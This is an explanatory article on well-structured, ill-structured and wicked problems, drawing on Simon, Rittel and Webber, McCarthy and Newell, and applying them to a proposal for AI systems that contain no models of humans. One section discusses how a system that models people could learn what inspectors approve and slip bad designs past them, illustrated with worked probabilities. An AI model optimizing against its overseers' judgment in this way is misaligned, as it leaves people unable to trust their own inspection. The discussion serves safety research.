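# Well-structured, ill-structured and wicked problems, and what they imply for AI systems without models of humans

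## The three kinds of problem and AI systems without models of humans

Researchers in artificial intelligence, design and public policy sort problems by how a solver can tell that the work is done. A well-structured problem has a definite test for a solution. An ill-structured problem has no complete test when work begins, and the solver learns along the way what a solution must satisfy. With a wicked problem, the people a solution affects disagree about what would count as success, and nobody has the authority to decide for all of them. These differences matter for a proposal in AI safety to build capable AI systems that contain no model of what people want or how they think. Such a system can't check its work against a model of human wishes, so the test for a solution has to come from somewhere else.

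### A theorem, a house and a freeway

In formal logic, a proof is a list of formulas that ends with the theorem. Each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. For example, one rule allows the solver to write "q" after "p" and "if p then q". A short program called a proof checker can check each step, and its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone finds it elegant. Herbert Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) treats theorem proving with such a checker as an apparently extreme case of a well-structured problem. A proof may still be very hard to find. The theorem-proving programs of the early 1970s usually failed on difficult theorems because they had too many possibilities to search. But anyone who finds a proof can confirm at once that the problem is solved.

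An architect designing a house has much less to go on. The client has given a rough budget and the size of the family or the number of rooms, which is too little to separate a good design from a bad one. Nobody has yet mentioned noise between the bedrooms or the view from the kitchen, and the client may have no opinion on either until they see a drawing. So the task begins without a definite criterion. (Simon sets aside the case of an architect who uses a standard plan, which avoids most of this difficulty.) By the end, the architect and client will normally have a list of requirements to check the plans against, and the client has the authority to accept the design.

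*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) gives siting a freeway as an example of a wicked problem. Rittel and Webber were writing while Americans protested against highway routes and other professional plans in the courts and in the streets. Engineers can estimate how much each route would cost and how many minutes it would save. Commuters may care about the minutes, but a family whose house stands on the route cares about the house, and shopkeepers on the old main road want the traffic to stay there. Many parties are entitled to judge the plan, but none can set a formal rule for deciding whether it is correct. Planners also can't build the road as a trial and then undo it, because by then people have moved and the money has been spent. They stop working on the problem when they run out of time, money or patience, and people can still dispute whether they solved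 anything after the road opens.

The three kinds of problem are not ranked by difficulty. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than three centuries, although mathematicians agreed throughout on what they were looking for. Choosing a freeway route is a wicked problem, but a planner can draw a route in an afternoon.

### Problem, goal test, problem space, stakeholder

Rittel and Webber describe a *problem* as a discrepancy between the state of affairs as it is and as it ought to be. A *goal test* is a procedure for deciding whether a proposed solution counts as a solution. In the simplest case, it works like a mathematical function that takes any candidate as input and returns yes or no. The proof checker is a goal test of this kind. The architect and client start with only parts of a goal test, and the freeway planners have several partial ones that give conflicting results.

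The *problem space* consists of the states that a solver can consider and the moves between them. In an old puzzle, for example, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and on neither bank may cannibals outnumber any missionaries present. Each state is a combination of the number of missionaries on the near bank, the number of cannibals there, and the side the boat is on. That gives at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states, some of which the rule forbids. There are five possible boatloads, so each state allows at most five moves. The goal test is whether the near bank is empty. A solver can write all of this down before making the first move.

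The space of a well-structured problem can be infinite. Formal logic allows infinitely many formulas, yet a page or two of definitions can fix which strings of symbols are formulas and which steps between them are legal. No such definitions cover all the options for designing a house. Simon lists geodesic domes, A-frames, ice and camel's hides among the structures and materials an architect might at some point consider, and argues that a new alternative could fall outside any list. For the freeway, the options might include a tunnel, a rail line or no road at all, and people disagree about which of these to consider.

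A *stakeholder* is a person or group affected by a solution, or entitled to judge it. A person can meet one condition without the other. For example, a child who will grow up beside the freeway is affected but has no vote, while a judge who hears the residents' lawsuit may live in another city. Theorems also have stakeholders, in the sense that somebody wanted the proof, but their opinions don't affect whether the proof is valid.

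A *well-structured problem* has a definite goal test and a problem space that the solver can state in advance. These are the core of Simon's six conditions. An *ill-structured problem* lacks some of this structure at the start, so the solver adds criteria, constraints or options during the work. A *wicked problem* is a planning problem with no definitive formulation, no final test and no agreed judge. Rittel and Webber ascribe ten properties to wicked problems and call the opposite kind "tame". They used "wicked" to mean malignant or tricky, not morally bad. The psychologist Robin Hogarth's "wicked" learning environments are a different idea, which *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* explains as a mismatch between the setting where people acquire information and the setting where they apply it. The lines between the three kinds of problem are disputed, and Simon held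 that no real boundary separates the well-structured from the ill-structured.

People can also move a problem from one kind to another by *formalization*, which means giving an ill-structured or wicked problem a stated goal test. A highway department might decide to choose the route with the lowest sum of construction cost and travel time, with each hour priced at the average wage. A computer can then find the best route on that measure. But whoever wrote the formula has already decided that a demolished neighbourhood counts for no more than the price of buying it. Rittel and Webber considered constructing the measure of performance the wicked part of the problem, and they thought it morally objectionable for a planner to tame such a problem prematurely. Simon was more relaxed about formalization, and thought that nearly every well-structured problem began as an ill-structured one that somebody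 prepared for a solver.

### What counts as a human model

Who does that preparing, and with what knowledge, matters a great deal for the safety proposal. The proposal's fullest early statement is a short essay, *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant. Kumar worked at the AI company DeepMind and was a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, where Garrabrant was a research fellow. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

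Kumar and Garrabrant start from the observation that human values are hard to write down. Much research on safe AGI therefore refers to values indirectly: the system learns a model from what people say they want, how they behave, or what they approve and disapprove of. Other designs imitate human thinking or conduct without trying to capture preferences. Kumar and Garrabrant call all of these *human models*, however the system acquired them. They expect an AI trained on human text and video to be much more likely to develop human models than one trained in a computer-generated virtual environment. On that reasoning, the large language models behind present-day chatbots are about as far from the proposal as a system can get, because developers train them on huge quantities of human writing.

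Most of their case depends on the definition's distinction between actual preferences and procedures for evaluating them. *Actual preferences* are what people want upon reflection, and people may not have full access to them. *Procedures for evaluating preferences* are stand-ins, such as approval, or what looks good to somebody with limited time and information. Human models are also stand-ins. A model that predicts with great accuracy whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome is accurate only about their answers, which may differ from what they want upon reflection. A perfect model of the client's approval would have predicted that the client would sincerely approve the drawings, but the client then found the finished kitchen too dark to cook in.

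The distinction between approval and actual preferences is somewhat harder to apply to the freeway. Kumar and Garrabrant write of "our actual preferences" as if there were one set of them. Rittel and Webber deny that planners have any theory for finding a socially best state when groups hold different values, and the commuter and the displaced family might disagree just as much after reflection. A wicked problem therefore involves both a gap between approval and actual preferences and a disagreement over whose preferences should count.

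### Why avoid human models

The main reason Kumar and Garrabrant give for avoiding models of humans is the loss of an *independent audit*. Before acting on a powerful system's proposal, people will want to inspect it using their own judgment. If training has already fitted the system's outputs to human judgment, their approval is weaker evidence that the proposal is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a score reflects knowledge if the student has learned the material, but increasingly reflects test-taking skill as it rises if the student has drilled on past papers. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once somebody optimizes for it. They add three further concerns. Bugs could do more damage in a system that contains information about people, through wrongly encoded values, manipulation, or threats by outsiders against the values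 it encodes. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and mistreating it would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". And because people pursue goals, a system that models them might produce parts that pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant consider this added risk small.

An example with invented numbers shows how the audit argument works and what it assumes. Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and inspectors pass nine in ten good designs and one in ten bad ones. A design that passes is then good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90 per cent. Now suppose the system has learned what inspectors like, so that eight in ten of its bad designs also pass. The probability drops to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), about 53 per cent, which is barely higher than the 50 per cent for designs that haven't been inspected. But this calculation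 assumes that the share of good designs stays at half. A system that models people may also produce better designs, because it has more information about what they need. If nine in ten of its designs were good, a design that passed would be good with probability 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.08), about 91 per cent, even with the compromised inspection. The case for avoiding human models therefore depends on whether they weaken inspection more than they improve designs. The essay gives reasons to worry about the first effect but measures neither.

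Leaving human models out does not make the audit fully independent either. If engineers reject a bad design, adjust the system and try again until a design passes, they are selecting for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant grant this, but consider the pressure weaker because it operates only between versions of the system, while a system with a human model can optimize against the engineers' judgment during every run.

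### The specification condition

A system that models people can use that model to learn which behaviour would be useful. If a system has no such model, somebody has to supply the information in another form. Kumar and Garrabrant say that useful tasks must become "well-specified, human-independent tasks", a formalization that only people working alone or systems that do not themselves model people may carry out.

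The two adjectives are separate requirements, because a task can be well specified and still depend on people. For example, a program might have to predict which of two poems most readers will prefer, and be scored against a file of recorded votes. The goal test is very clear, but the program can only do well by building a model of readers. A definite goal test is therefore necessary to meet this condition, but not sufficient.

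Theorem proving, one of the essay's two examples along with manufacturing with atomic precision, meets both demands, at least once somebody has stated the theorem. The audit argument is also weakest here, since a sound proof checker gives the same result however much the prover has learned about human psychology. The house is harder because, although a system without human models could search for plans that satisfy given floor areas, structural loads, heat losses and a cost ceiling, people would have to write out those requirements. They would then have done the part of the architect's work that involves finding out what the client cares about. For the freeway, they would first have to agree on whose objections count and for how much.

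Many people would now also give that preliminary work to an AI system, which would interview the client or read the residents' submissions, infer what they want, and draft the objective. The condition rules this out, because the system would need a human model to do it. People would most like such help with tasks that have no goal test. In those tasks, inspection depends on human judgment, and if the audit argument is right, this is where a human model weakens inspection most.

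## What a goal test is and when a problem has one

The idea of defining a problem by its test is older than Simon's paper. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* in the summer of 1952 and published it in 1956 in a volume of papers on automata. McCarthy calls a problem *well-defined* if there is a test for proposed solutions, and if the test confirms a correct solution in a finite number of steps.

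The definition requires the test to confirm a correct solution in finite time, but on an incorrect one the test may either report failure or run forever. Suppose the task is to find an input that makes a certain program stop. The obvious test is to run the program on the proposed input and see if it stops. If it is still running, the input may be wrong, or the program may need more time. McCarthy accepts this as a well-defined problem. Unlike a well-structured problem, a well-defined one can have states and moves that nobody can list in advance, because McCarthy requires only the test.

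### Solving a problem by running its test backwards

A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. Any mechanical test can run on one, so McCarthy represents tests as Turing machines and gives each machine a number. He writes f_m(n) for the result when machine m starts with the number n, and there is no result if the machine never stops. A problem is then a pair (m, r), where r is the result the solver wants, and a solution is any n for which f_m(n) = r. A solver has to compute a function g such that f_m(g(m, r)) = r. This means working back from the result to an input, which mathematicians call inverting the function.

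For example, let machine m return 1 if n lies between 1 and 8,051 and divides 8,051 exactly, and 0 otherwise. With r = 1, the problem is to find a factor of 8,051. A solver that tries 2, 3, 4 and so on gets 0 eighty-one times and then 1 at n = 83, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. If we replace 8,051 with the product of two fifty-digit primes, checking a candidate still takes one division, but this solver has to try about 10⁴⁹ candidates or more. At a billion billion candidates a second, that would take about 3 × 10²³ years.

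The test may also never finish on some candidates, so a solver that tries them in order might wait forever on candidate 1 and never reach candidate 2. McCarthy therefore limits the number of steps. The solver can run the test on candidate 1 for one step, then on candidates 1 and 2 for two steps each, then on candidates 1, 2 and 3 for three steps each, and so on. If candidate 2 passes after three steps, the solver finds out in the third round, even if the test on candidate 1 never ends.

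This procedure solves every well-defined problem that has a solution. But if there is no solution, it may run forever. One example is the search for an odd perfect number, meaning an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, as the even number 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3. Anyone can test a candidate by adding up its divisors. If no such number exists, the search never ends, and it never looks any different from a search that is about to succeed. No program can avoid this for all problems, because no Turing machine can detect every case in which there is no solution.

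McCarthy compared the method to looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays in some order. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) repeated the definition and called for a theory of efficient calculation that would rule out such methods. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey he finished in 1960, Minsky wrote that all well-defined problems are trivial in one sense, since blind search will eventually find any solution that exists. But he thought blind search too slow for any problem "worthy of the name". He wrote that searching every path would involve about 10⁴⁰ move choices for checkers and 10¹²⁰ for chess.

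Part of the trouble is that a bare test gives no sign that the solver is getting closer. In the factoring example, 82 returns 0 just as 2 does, although 82 is right next to a solution. Knowledge of the subject helps much more. Any odd number with two factors is a difference of two squares, because a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b). The solver can therefore look for a square that exceeds 8,051 by another square. The first one to try is 90², which is 8,100, and it exceeds 8,051 by 49, or 7². The factors are 90 − 7 = 83 and 90 + 7 = 97, so the solver has needed one trial instead of eighty-two. (It is this quick only because the two factors are close together.)

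McCarthy's 1952 methods had no access to facts like that one. He explained in his 1982 *Commentary on "The inversion ..."* that they worked backwards from the test and used neither common sense nor knowledge of the subject. The idea "didn't seem promising" to him even at the time. He spent most of that period on methods that did use facts, but he couldn't make them definite enough that summer, so he settled for a more limited topic.

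The 1956 paper ends with a remark about problems that are worthwhile but not well-defined. Their answers can be more or less satisfactory, but there is no way to decide in a reasonable time whether a given answer could be improved. A delivery company that wants the shortest route through 200 towns has this kind of problem. The dispatcher can tell which of two routes is shorter, but may not be able to tell whether an even shorter one exists. Minsky pointed out that a way of comparing two attempts doesn't define a goal, although it lets a machine do the best it can within a time limit. If the company instead asks for any route under 3,000 kilometres, the dispatcher can test whether a route meets the goal.

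The remark doesn't quite fit the definition, though. There are finitely many routes through 200 towns, so comparing a proposed route with all the others would show in a finite number of steps whether it is the shortest. The problem is therefore well-defined unless the check must also finish in a reasonable time, a condition that appears in the remark but not in the definition.

### Simon's six conditions and the General Problem Solver

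Simon turned reasonable time into an explicit condition. He considered a formal definition of "well structured problem" impossible, and instead collected six requirements that people had proposed at one time or another. A problem is well structured to the extent that it meets some or all of them:

1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it.
2. At least one problem space can represent the starting state, the goal, and every other state that the solver may reach or consider along the way.
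3. The space can also represent the moves. These include the legal ones and any others the solver might consider, such as putting three people in the missionaries' boat before remembering that it holds two.
4. Any knowledge that the solver can acquire about the problem fits into one or more problem spaces.
5. If solving the problem means acting on the outside world, the solver's description of what each action does matches the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
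6. All of this holds in practice as well as in principle. The basic steps take a practicable amount of computation, and the solver can get the information it needs with a practicable amount of search.

Under the sixth condition, whether a problem is well structured depends partly on who is solving it. What counts as practicable depends on the solver's computing power and, Simon adds, its patience, so a problem may be well structured for one machine but not for another.

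Simon then asks whether any problem that people can give to the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program he and Allen Newell developed with colleagues in the late 1950s, is well structured. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), Newell and Simon described GPS as perhaps the first attempt to separate general problem-solving methods from the details of particular tasks. GPS needed five inputs: a description of the goal or a test for it, a vocabulary for describing states, a set of operators that change one state into another, a list of differences between states, and a "table of connections" showing which operators help remove which differences.

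William Rapaport's *G.P.S. (continued)* (2001) reproduces a complete set of these inputs from a 1971 textbook by James Slagle. A monkey is at one place on the floor, a box is at another, and bananas hang above a third. The goal is a state in which the monkey's hand contains the bananas. The vocabulary covers the monkey's place, the box's place and the contents of the hand. The monkey can be at any of the three places or on the box, so there are at most 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states. The four operators are walking, moving the box, climbing it and taking the bananas, and most have conditions. For example, to take the bananas, the monkey must be on the box and the box must be under the bananas. There are three differences, one for each item in the vocabulary, and the specification ranks the contents of the hand as the hardest to change. The table of connections doesn't narrow the choice of operator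 in this case, because it lists every operator as worth trying for every difference.

GPS compares the starting state with the goal and begins with the hardest difference, the monkey's empty hand. Taking the bananas would remove that difference, but the conditions for taking them don't hold yet, so GPS makes those conditions into subgoals and works back until it reaches something the monkey can do at once. The finished plan is to walk to the box, move it under the bananas, climb up, and take the bananas.

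Simon matches the first three inputs with his first three conditions and the last two with the fourth. The fifth condition doesn't apply, because GPS works on a description, not a real box. GPS meets the sixth because it can carry out each operator and each test quickly. It still can't solve every problem in this form, because some have no solution and others would take far too many operators to solve.

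### Two checks: proofs and chess

Finding a proof in formal logic seems the problem most likely to meet the six conditions, and a mechanical proof checker does meet the first. The second and third are a little awkward to apply. If the problem space contains only properly formed formulas, the solver can't even consider a string of symbols that isn't one. Solvers also often work backwards from formulas they haven't proved yet, so the legal steps of a proof don't determine which steps a solver may want to consider.

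The fourth condition causes the most difficulty, because a good solver uses knowledge from outside the logic. An example is proving the formula ((p → q) → p) → p, where the arrow means "if … then". Deriving it from axioms line by line takes some ingenuity, but it is easier to show that a proof must exist by checking when the formula is true. An arrow statement is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. If p is true, the whole formula is true, because its right side is p. If p is false, then p → q is true, which makes (p → q) → p false and the whole formula true. By a general theorem about this logic, every formula that is true in all cases has a proof. Both the truth values and the theorem lie outside the space of formulas and legal steps in which the problem was stated.

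People also borrow ideas from proofs of similar theorems, and ingenuity generally means going beyond the stated space. Simon notes that programs of his day could already use analogies and reason about a logic from outside it. He concludes that, if the fourth condition requires the solver to have all its resources from the start, finding proofs is not a well-structured problem for every solver.

Simon's conclusion is about how solvers find proofs. It doesn't change the goal test, which is one reason AI developers can now use proof checkers to train systems on mathematics.

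In chess, the goal test itself is in doubt. The best move is well defined in principle, because someone could mark every finished game as a win, draw or loss and then reason backwards, one move at a time, to the position on the board. But with some 10¹²⁰ move choices, nobody can do this from the opening, so a program uses an approximate *evaluation function*, a formula that scores positions. A crude one might count nine points for a queen, five for a rook and one for a pawn. Suppose a program with this formula looks three moves ahead and finds a way to win a queen. The move scores plus nine, the highest of any available, so the program plays it, and on the fourth move its opponent delivers checkmate.

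Simon says it would be easy to define a well-structured game of approximate "chess", in which winning means getting the highest score from the formula. But the scores are only predictions about the real game, and the opponent's moves can prove them wrong. A player can take back a move while thinking but not after making it, and an unexpected reply leaves the player with a new problem. Simon therefore considers chess well structured "in the small", while the player is thinking about one move, and ill structured "in the large", over a whole game.

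When Simon was writing, the best chess programs had only modest ability. Programs now beat every human player, though they still rely on approximate evaluation in most positions, so a task can be ill structured by Simon's standards and still suit machines very well. For endings with only a few pieces left, programmers have worked out the exact result of every position and stored it in tables, so a program can look up the best move. The sixth condition would lead us to expect this once computers became powerful enough.

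### Whether a test exists, what it costs, and whether anyone can pass it

These examples involve three questions that people easily confuse: whether a test exists, whether anyone has the resources to run it, and whether a solver can find a solution that passes.

| Task | Does a test exist? | Can anyone afford to run it? | Can a solver find a solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 8,051 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
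| Factor the product of two 300-digit primes | Yes | Yes, it takes one division | Not with known methods on today's computers |
| Prove a difficult theorem in formal logic | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Choose the best first move in chess | Yes, in principle | No | Perhaps, but nobody could confirm it |
| Design the architect's house, at the first meeting | Only in part | Only for the part that exists | Too early to say |

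Newell and Simon say that to state a problem is to specify a test for solutions and a generator, a process that produces candidates. They point out that knowing how to test a solution doesn't mean knowing how to construct one. Chess players have a simple test for checkmate and can generate legal moves, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves. The gap is even clearer in factoring large numbers, where testing a candidate factor takes a single division.

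People can also find a solution without being able to verify it. Over the centuries, chess players have opened millions of games with the king's pawn. That may be the best first move, but they still can't verify it.

The amount of work a test takes matters most for formalization. When the real test takes too much work, people usually replace it with an easier one, as chess programmers do with an evaluation function. The solver then has a definite test it can run, but it is working on a different problem. In chess, the players eventually find out how good the substitute was, because the game ends and both can recognize checkmate. A formula for choosing a freeway route gets no such final check. If an AI system without models of humans worked from that formula, the people who chose the formula would have to notice for themselves when a high score stopped meaning a good result.

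### Are there any well-structured problems?

Simon draws his best-known conclusion from these two cases. He writes that, with a little exaggeration, there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalized for a solver. He thinks definite structure is largely an illusion that arises when people confuse the actual problem a limited solver faces with an idealized problem set for a solver with unlimited power.

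Even puzzles need preparation. Saul Amarel, in *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*, reformulated the missionaries and cannibals puzzle five times, each time making it easier to solve. He observed that the wording of the puzzle doesn't determine a unique set of actions. In one version, putting one person in the boat, crossing the river and letting one person out are separate actions. In another, a whole group crosses and gets out in a single action. The choice of states also matters. A solver that tracks the boat and each of the six people by name has 2⁷ = 128 possible arrangements, even if it ignores the time people spend in the boat. One that tracks the boat but only counts how many of each group are on the near bank has 32. The monkey's problem required even more preparation, because whoever wrote the operators had already noticed that a monkey can climb on a box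 to reach the bananas. Noticing this would be most of the problem for a real monkey.

Simon's claim combines two points that don't apply equally to all problems. The first is that limited solvers have to replace the real test with an approximation. This is true of chess but not of formal proofs, where a checker can apply the exact test with little computation. The second is that somebody has to turn a situation into states, moves and a goal before a program can start. This applies much more widely, though some mathematical questions need almost no preparation, such as whether 8,051 has a factor other than 1 and itself.

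Newell and Simon argued that, if the claim is right, solving a problem takes real thinking even after people have prepared it, so programs do more than clerical work. If all the real thinking were in the preparation, somebody who faced a series of similar tasks would find only the first one a problem, because the preparation would already be done for the rest. But people who learned the rules of chess as children still find each new game hard.

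Simon accepted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into giving problems structure, and only a fraction into solving them afterwards. He also thought machines could do some of the structuring. He and J. R. Hayes had recently built a program that read instructions for simple problems in ordinary language and turned them into input for a solver like GPS. But the program needed written instructions, and an architect's client can't write down requirements that nobody has thought of yet.

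## How an ill-structured problem acquires criteria during the work

Simon's explanation of where missing requirements come from builds on a study of a composer. Around 1960, the psychologist Walter Reitman and the Chilean pianist Marta Sánchez, colleagues at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, recorded a composer thinking aloud as he wrote a fugue at the piano. In a fugue, several voices take up the same theme in turn, under strict rules about how they fit together. According to Bell (2020), in *On fugues and functionalism*, the transcript is 150 pages long.

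Near the start, the composer looks for a second melody to go with the main theme. He tries one with a stretched-out syncopated rhythm and rejects it at once because it repeats the theme. His task was only to write a fugue, and this objection arose from what he had just tried. Bell (2021) explains in *Two Musical Episodes at the Piano Keyboard* that Reitman used the moment as an example of "constraint proliferation", in which the work so far leads the solver to announce further conditions for a valid solution.

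Reitman used "constraint" for anything that goes into the definition of a problem. The composer began with one main constraint, that the result be a fugue. Reitman called this an *open constraint* because it was incompletely specified. He compared the next steps to the way grammar expands a sentence into a subject and a predicate, and may then expand the subject into an article and a noun phrase. The composer expands "fugue" into an exposition, a development and a conclusion, then "exposition" into thematic material and material to set against it, and so on down to short musical ideas. The composer has more to check at each level.

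The recording shows that a person can start with almost no criteria for testing a solution and acquire them while working. Because it covers only one composer, it can't show how people in general solve such problems.

### The architect's next small problem

Simon thought an architect works in much the same way. The design process he describes is imagined, not one he observed. The client supplies some needs and a budget, which the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it as a constraint. The architect uses these to work out a few overall figures, such as the floor area. The phrase "designing a house" also reminds the architect of other things to settle early, including the character of the lot, the number of storeys, the type of frame and the materials. The architect remembers a rough order of work too, but no one ever has a complete procedure or all the information.

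The architect then divides the house into a floor plan and a structure, much as Reitman's composer divided the fugue into parts. The structure divides into supports, roofing, outer walls and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and electricity. The architect thinks of each part's requirements when he or she reaches that part. For the heating, the architect recalls or looks up that the house should stay at 70 °F, that the coldest likely temperature outside is −5 °F, and how fast the proposed walls let heat through. The architect also thinks of several possible fuels and ways of distributing the heat.

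Suppose, for example, that the house has 2,000 square feet of outer surface, and each square foot loses 0.1 BTU an hour for every degree that the inside is warmer than the outside. (A BTU, or British thermal unit, is roughly the heat from burning one match.) On the coldest night the difference is 75 degrees, so the house loses 2,000 × 0.1 × 75 = 15,000 BTU an hour. Any boiler that supplies at least that much passes. The architect now has a definite test for a boiler and a short list of boilers to try, but still has no test for a good house. In Simon's terms, the problem is well structured in the small and ill structured in the large, like a game of chess.

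Simon draws the process as a loop between two mechanisms. The first, a problem solver like GPS, works on an *immediate problem space*, which holds the current goals, constraints, specifications and ways of generating alternatives. The second, a "noticing and evoking" mechanism, looks for familiar features in that space and in the drawings and models outside it. When it recognizes one, it retrieves related information from long-term memory and adds it to the problem space or uses it to replace something already there. It can interrupt the solver to do this, and the solver then continues with a slightly different problem.

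For example, suppose the solver has placed a bathroom above the dining room because the floor areas fit. The noticing mechanism detects a waste pipe over a ceiling and retrieves the fact that people below will hear water running through it. The solver now has a constraint that nobody had to think of at the first meeting with the client. It can satisfy this constraint by moving the bathroom or insulating the pipe.

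Simon argues that collecting everything relevant at the outset would not give the solver one fixed problem, because the solver works one step at a time and can use only a few pieces of information in each step. Even if all the relevant facts were in one part of its memory, it would have to find the right ones at the right moment, and an observer would still see its attention move from one small problem to the next. Simon concludes that any problem will look ill structured to such a solver if the store of potentially relevant knowledge is large enough.

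This reply is about how the solver finds information during the work. The architect's difficulty is that nobody has a complete list. The reply doesn't show that such a list would be useless, because somebody could still check the finished house against every item.

Information from the outside world can change the problem just as a memory can. An architect who looks at a model may see relations between parts of the building that the plans didn't reveal. Simon's other example is a robot that moves around a real environment. Its internal description of the environment leaves out most of the detail and predicts the effects of its actions imperfectly, so the robot has to keep revising it. The robot's problem is well structured at each moment but changes from one moment to the next.

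### Fourteen departments and a battleship

To show that this picture is realistic, Simon quotes a 1923 account by Sir Oswyn Murray, the Admiralty's senior civil servant, of how the British navy designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord and an assistant first state in general terms the speed, range, weapons and armour they want. The Director of Naval Construction sketches several possible ships, with estimates of size and cost, and the Sea Lords settle on the general lines of one of them. The engineers then agree where the engines, propeller shafts and funnels will go, while the ordnance department places the guns and ammunition stores. Once these departments agree, specialists in torpedoes and electrical equipment join in, followed by those responsible for boats, anchors, wireless and navigation. Some fourteen departments help settle the final arrangements.

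The specialists do the job that long-term memory does for the architect. No one person has to remember everything about guns and anchors, as long as somebody consults the right department at the right stage. Each group gets a fairly well-structured task, such as fitting the ammunition stores under guns whose position is already known. Simon points out that the process as a whole still meets none of his six conditions.

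The navy also keeps track of requirements more carefully than the architect does once they have come up. Murray says the most difficult stage comes near the end, when the departments discover that their requirements overlap and that they can't all have the best arrangement. They meet and choose the compromises that will least reduce the ship's value. The design then goes to the Board of Admiralty for approval.

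Murray described how the system was supposed to work, and his account includes no forgotten requirement or failed ship. It is good evidence that organizations divide design in this way, but weaker evidence that the method reliably catches what matters. The method is also helped by the departments serving one navy and by a board that can end their arguments. Both conditions are missing when the parties to a plan have no common authority.

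### Conflicting parts and forgotten requirements

Dividing a design into small problems makes it easy to neglect the connections between them. Suppose our architect has chosen a boiler that supplies 20,000 BTU an hour for a house that needs 15,000. The client then sees a model and asks for 300 square feet of window in place of wall. If each square foot of glass loses 1.1 BTU an hour per degree, the house now loses (1,700 × 0.1 + 300 × 1.1) × 75 = 37,500 BTU an hour. The new windows may pass every test the architect applies to windows, but the boiler is now too small, and the family won't find out until winter unless somebody repeats the heating calculation.

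Simon says that every design process of similar complexity has side effects of this kind. The finished design may meet every requirement the architect thinks of during the final check and still violate one that it met earlier, and the architect may or may not be aware of the violation.

A requirement may also never come to mind. The architect's final check covers only what came up during the work, so a design can pass it and still lack something the family will miss every day. A different search might have produced a stricter test, because the test for the house is partly a result of the search, whereas the test in McCarthy's well-defined problems is set beforehand and doesn't depend on how the solver searches.

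Architects can reduce these risks by dividing the house into parts that affect each other as little as possible, and training teaches them which divisions do the least damage. They can also settle some matters early for the whole building, such as its style, so that these decisions constrain every part. But the order of work then affects the result. An architect who designs the front of the house before the floor plan will produce a different kind of house from one who arranges the rooms first, even if neither set out to work in a particular style.

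Some problems appear only once the building exists. Simon mentions that New York's air changed the colour of the Seagram Building in a way nobody predicted, and that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked. Wright presumably required his roofs to be waterproof, so recalling a requirement is not enough if the drawings and models can't show whether the building will meet it.

### Weak methods for problems with little structure

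Simon's loop describes how a problem changes, but gives less guidance on how the solver should attack it at any given moment. Allen Newell had considered this in *Heuristic Programming: Ill-Structured Problems* (1969), which NASA's *Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1980) reprints. Newell proposed that a problem looks ill structured to a solver when the solver's available methods fall below some threshold of power. For example, choosing a warehouse site will look well structured to a firm that already has a good procedure for it, but ill structured to a firm that has only its general problem-solving ability.

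In Newell's account, general ability is a collection of weak methods. A *weak method* requires very little information about a problem, so it is widely applicable but not very effective. The weakest is *generate and test*, which tries one candidate at a time, as the simplest solver did when looking for a factor of 8,051. Newell's example is opening a combination lock "when in desperation". A lock that takes three numbers from 0 to 99 has a million combinations, and trying them all at five seconds each would take about 58 days. Somebody who already knows the first number has only 10,000 left to try, which takes about 14 hours. People who have lost a sock and can't remember where they last saw it also fall back on generate and test, searching the room one place at a time.

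Knowing the first number helps because the person no longer generates combinations that are bound to fail. *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods* develops this idea into a theory of problem-solving methods. It starts from Newell's view that all methods are improvements on one fundamental method, and moves parts of the test into the process that generates candidates. This produces several other weak methods, such as hill climbing, in which the solver repeatedly moves to a better neighbouring candidate. But some of the derivations also need other changes to the program.

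Weak methods are of limited use without such improvements. Sacerdoti's *Problem Solving Tactics* calls them general but insufficient in practice for problems of any significant complexity. An architect who drew houses at random and tested each one would never finish. Simon's architect avoids this by dividing the house into small problems that have strong methods, such as the formula for heat loss. But to discover what else the house needs, the architect still depends on something jogging a memory, which is a very weak method.

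Newell had assumed that more information about a problem allows a more powerful method, but he wrote that this part of his account stood on "foundations of sand". There are clear exceptions. For example, a factory may have a fast method for finding the cheapest mix of products when the quantities can be fractions. If the manager adds that the factory can't make half a lorry, the problem has one more condition and becomes harder.

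Newell also considered vague information a major gap. Existing ways of handling vagueness all attach it to something definite, as when a weather forecast gives an uncertain event a probability of 30 per cent. But he thought that people with ill-structured problems often have nothing definite, not even a probability. He said that the question of what an ill-structured problem is would remain only half answered until somebody explained what these people do have.

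### Whether ill-structured problems need a new kind of process

Reitman had responded to the fugue by designing a different sort of program, a model of thinking called Argus. It passed activation around a network of concepts, so that several parts could change at once. Bell reports that Reitman built the program's basic structure to allow interruptions. Reitman described Argus as much less single-minded than GPS and less in control of what it remembered and forgot. He also held that solving ill-defined problems requires creativity.

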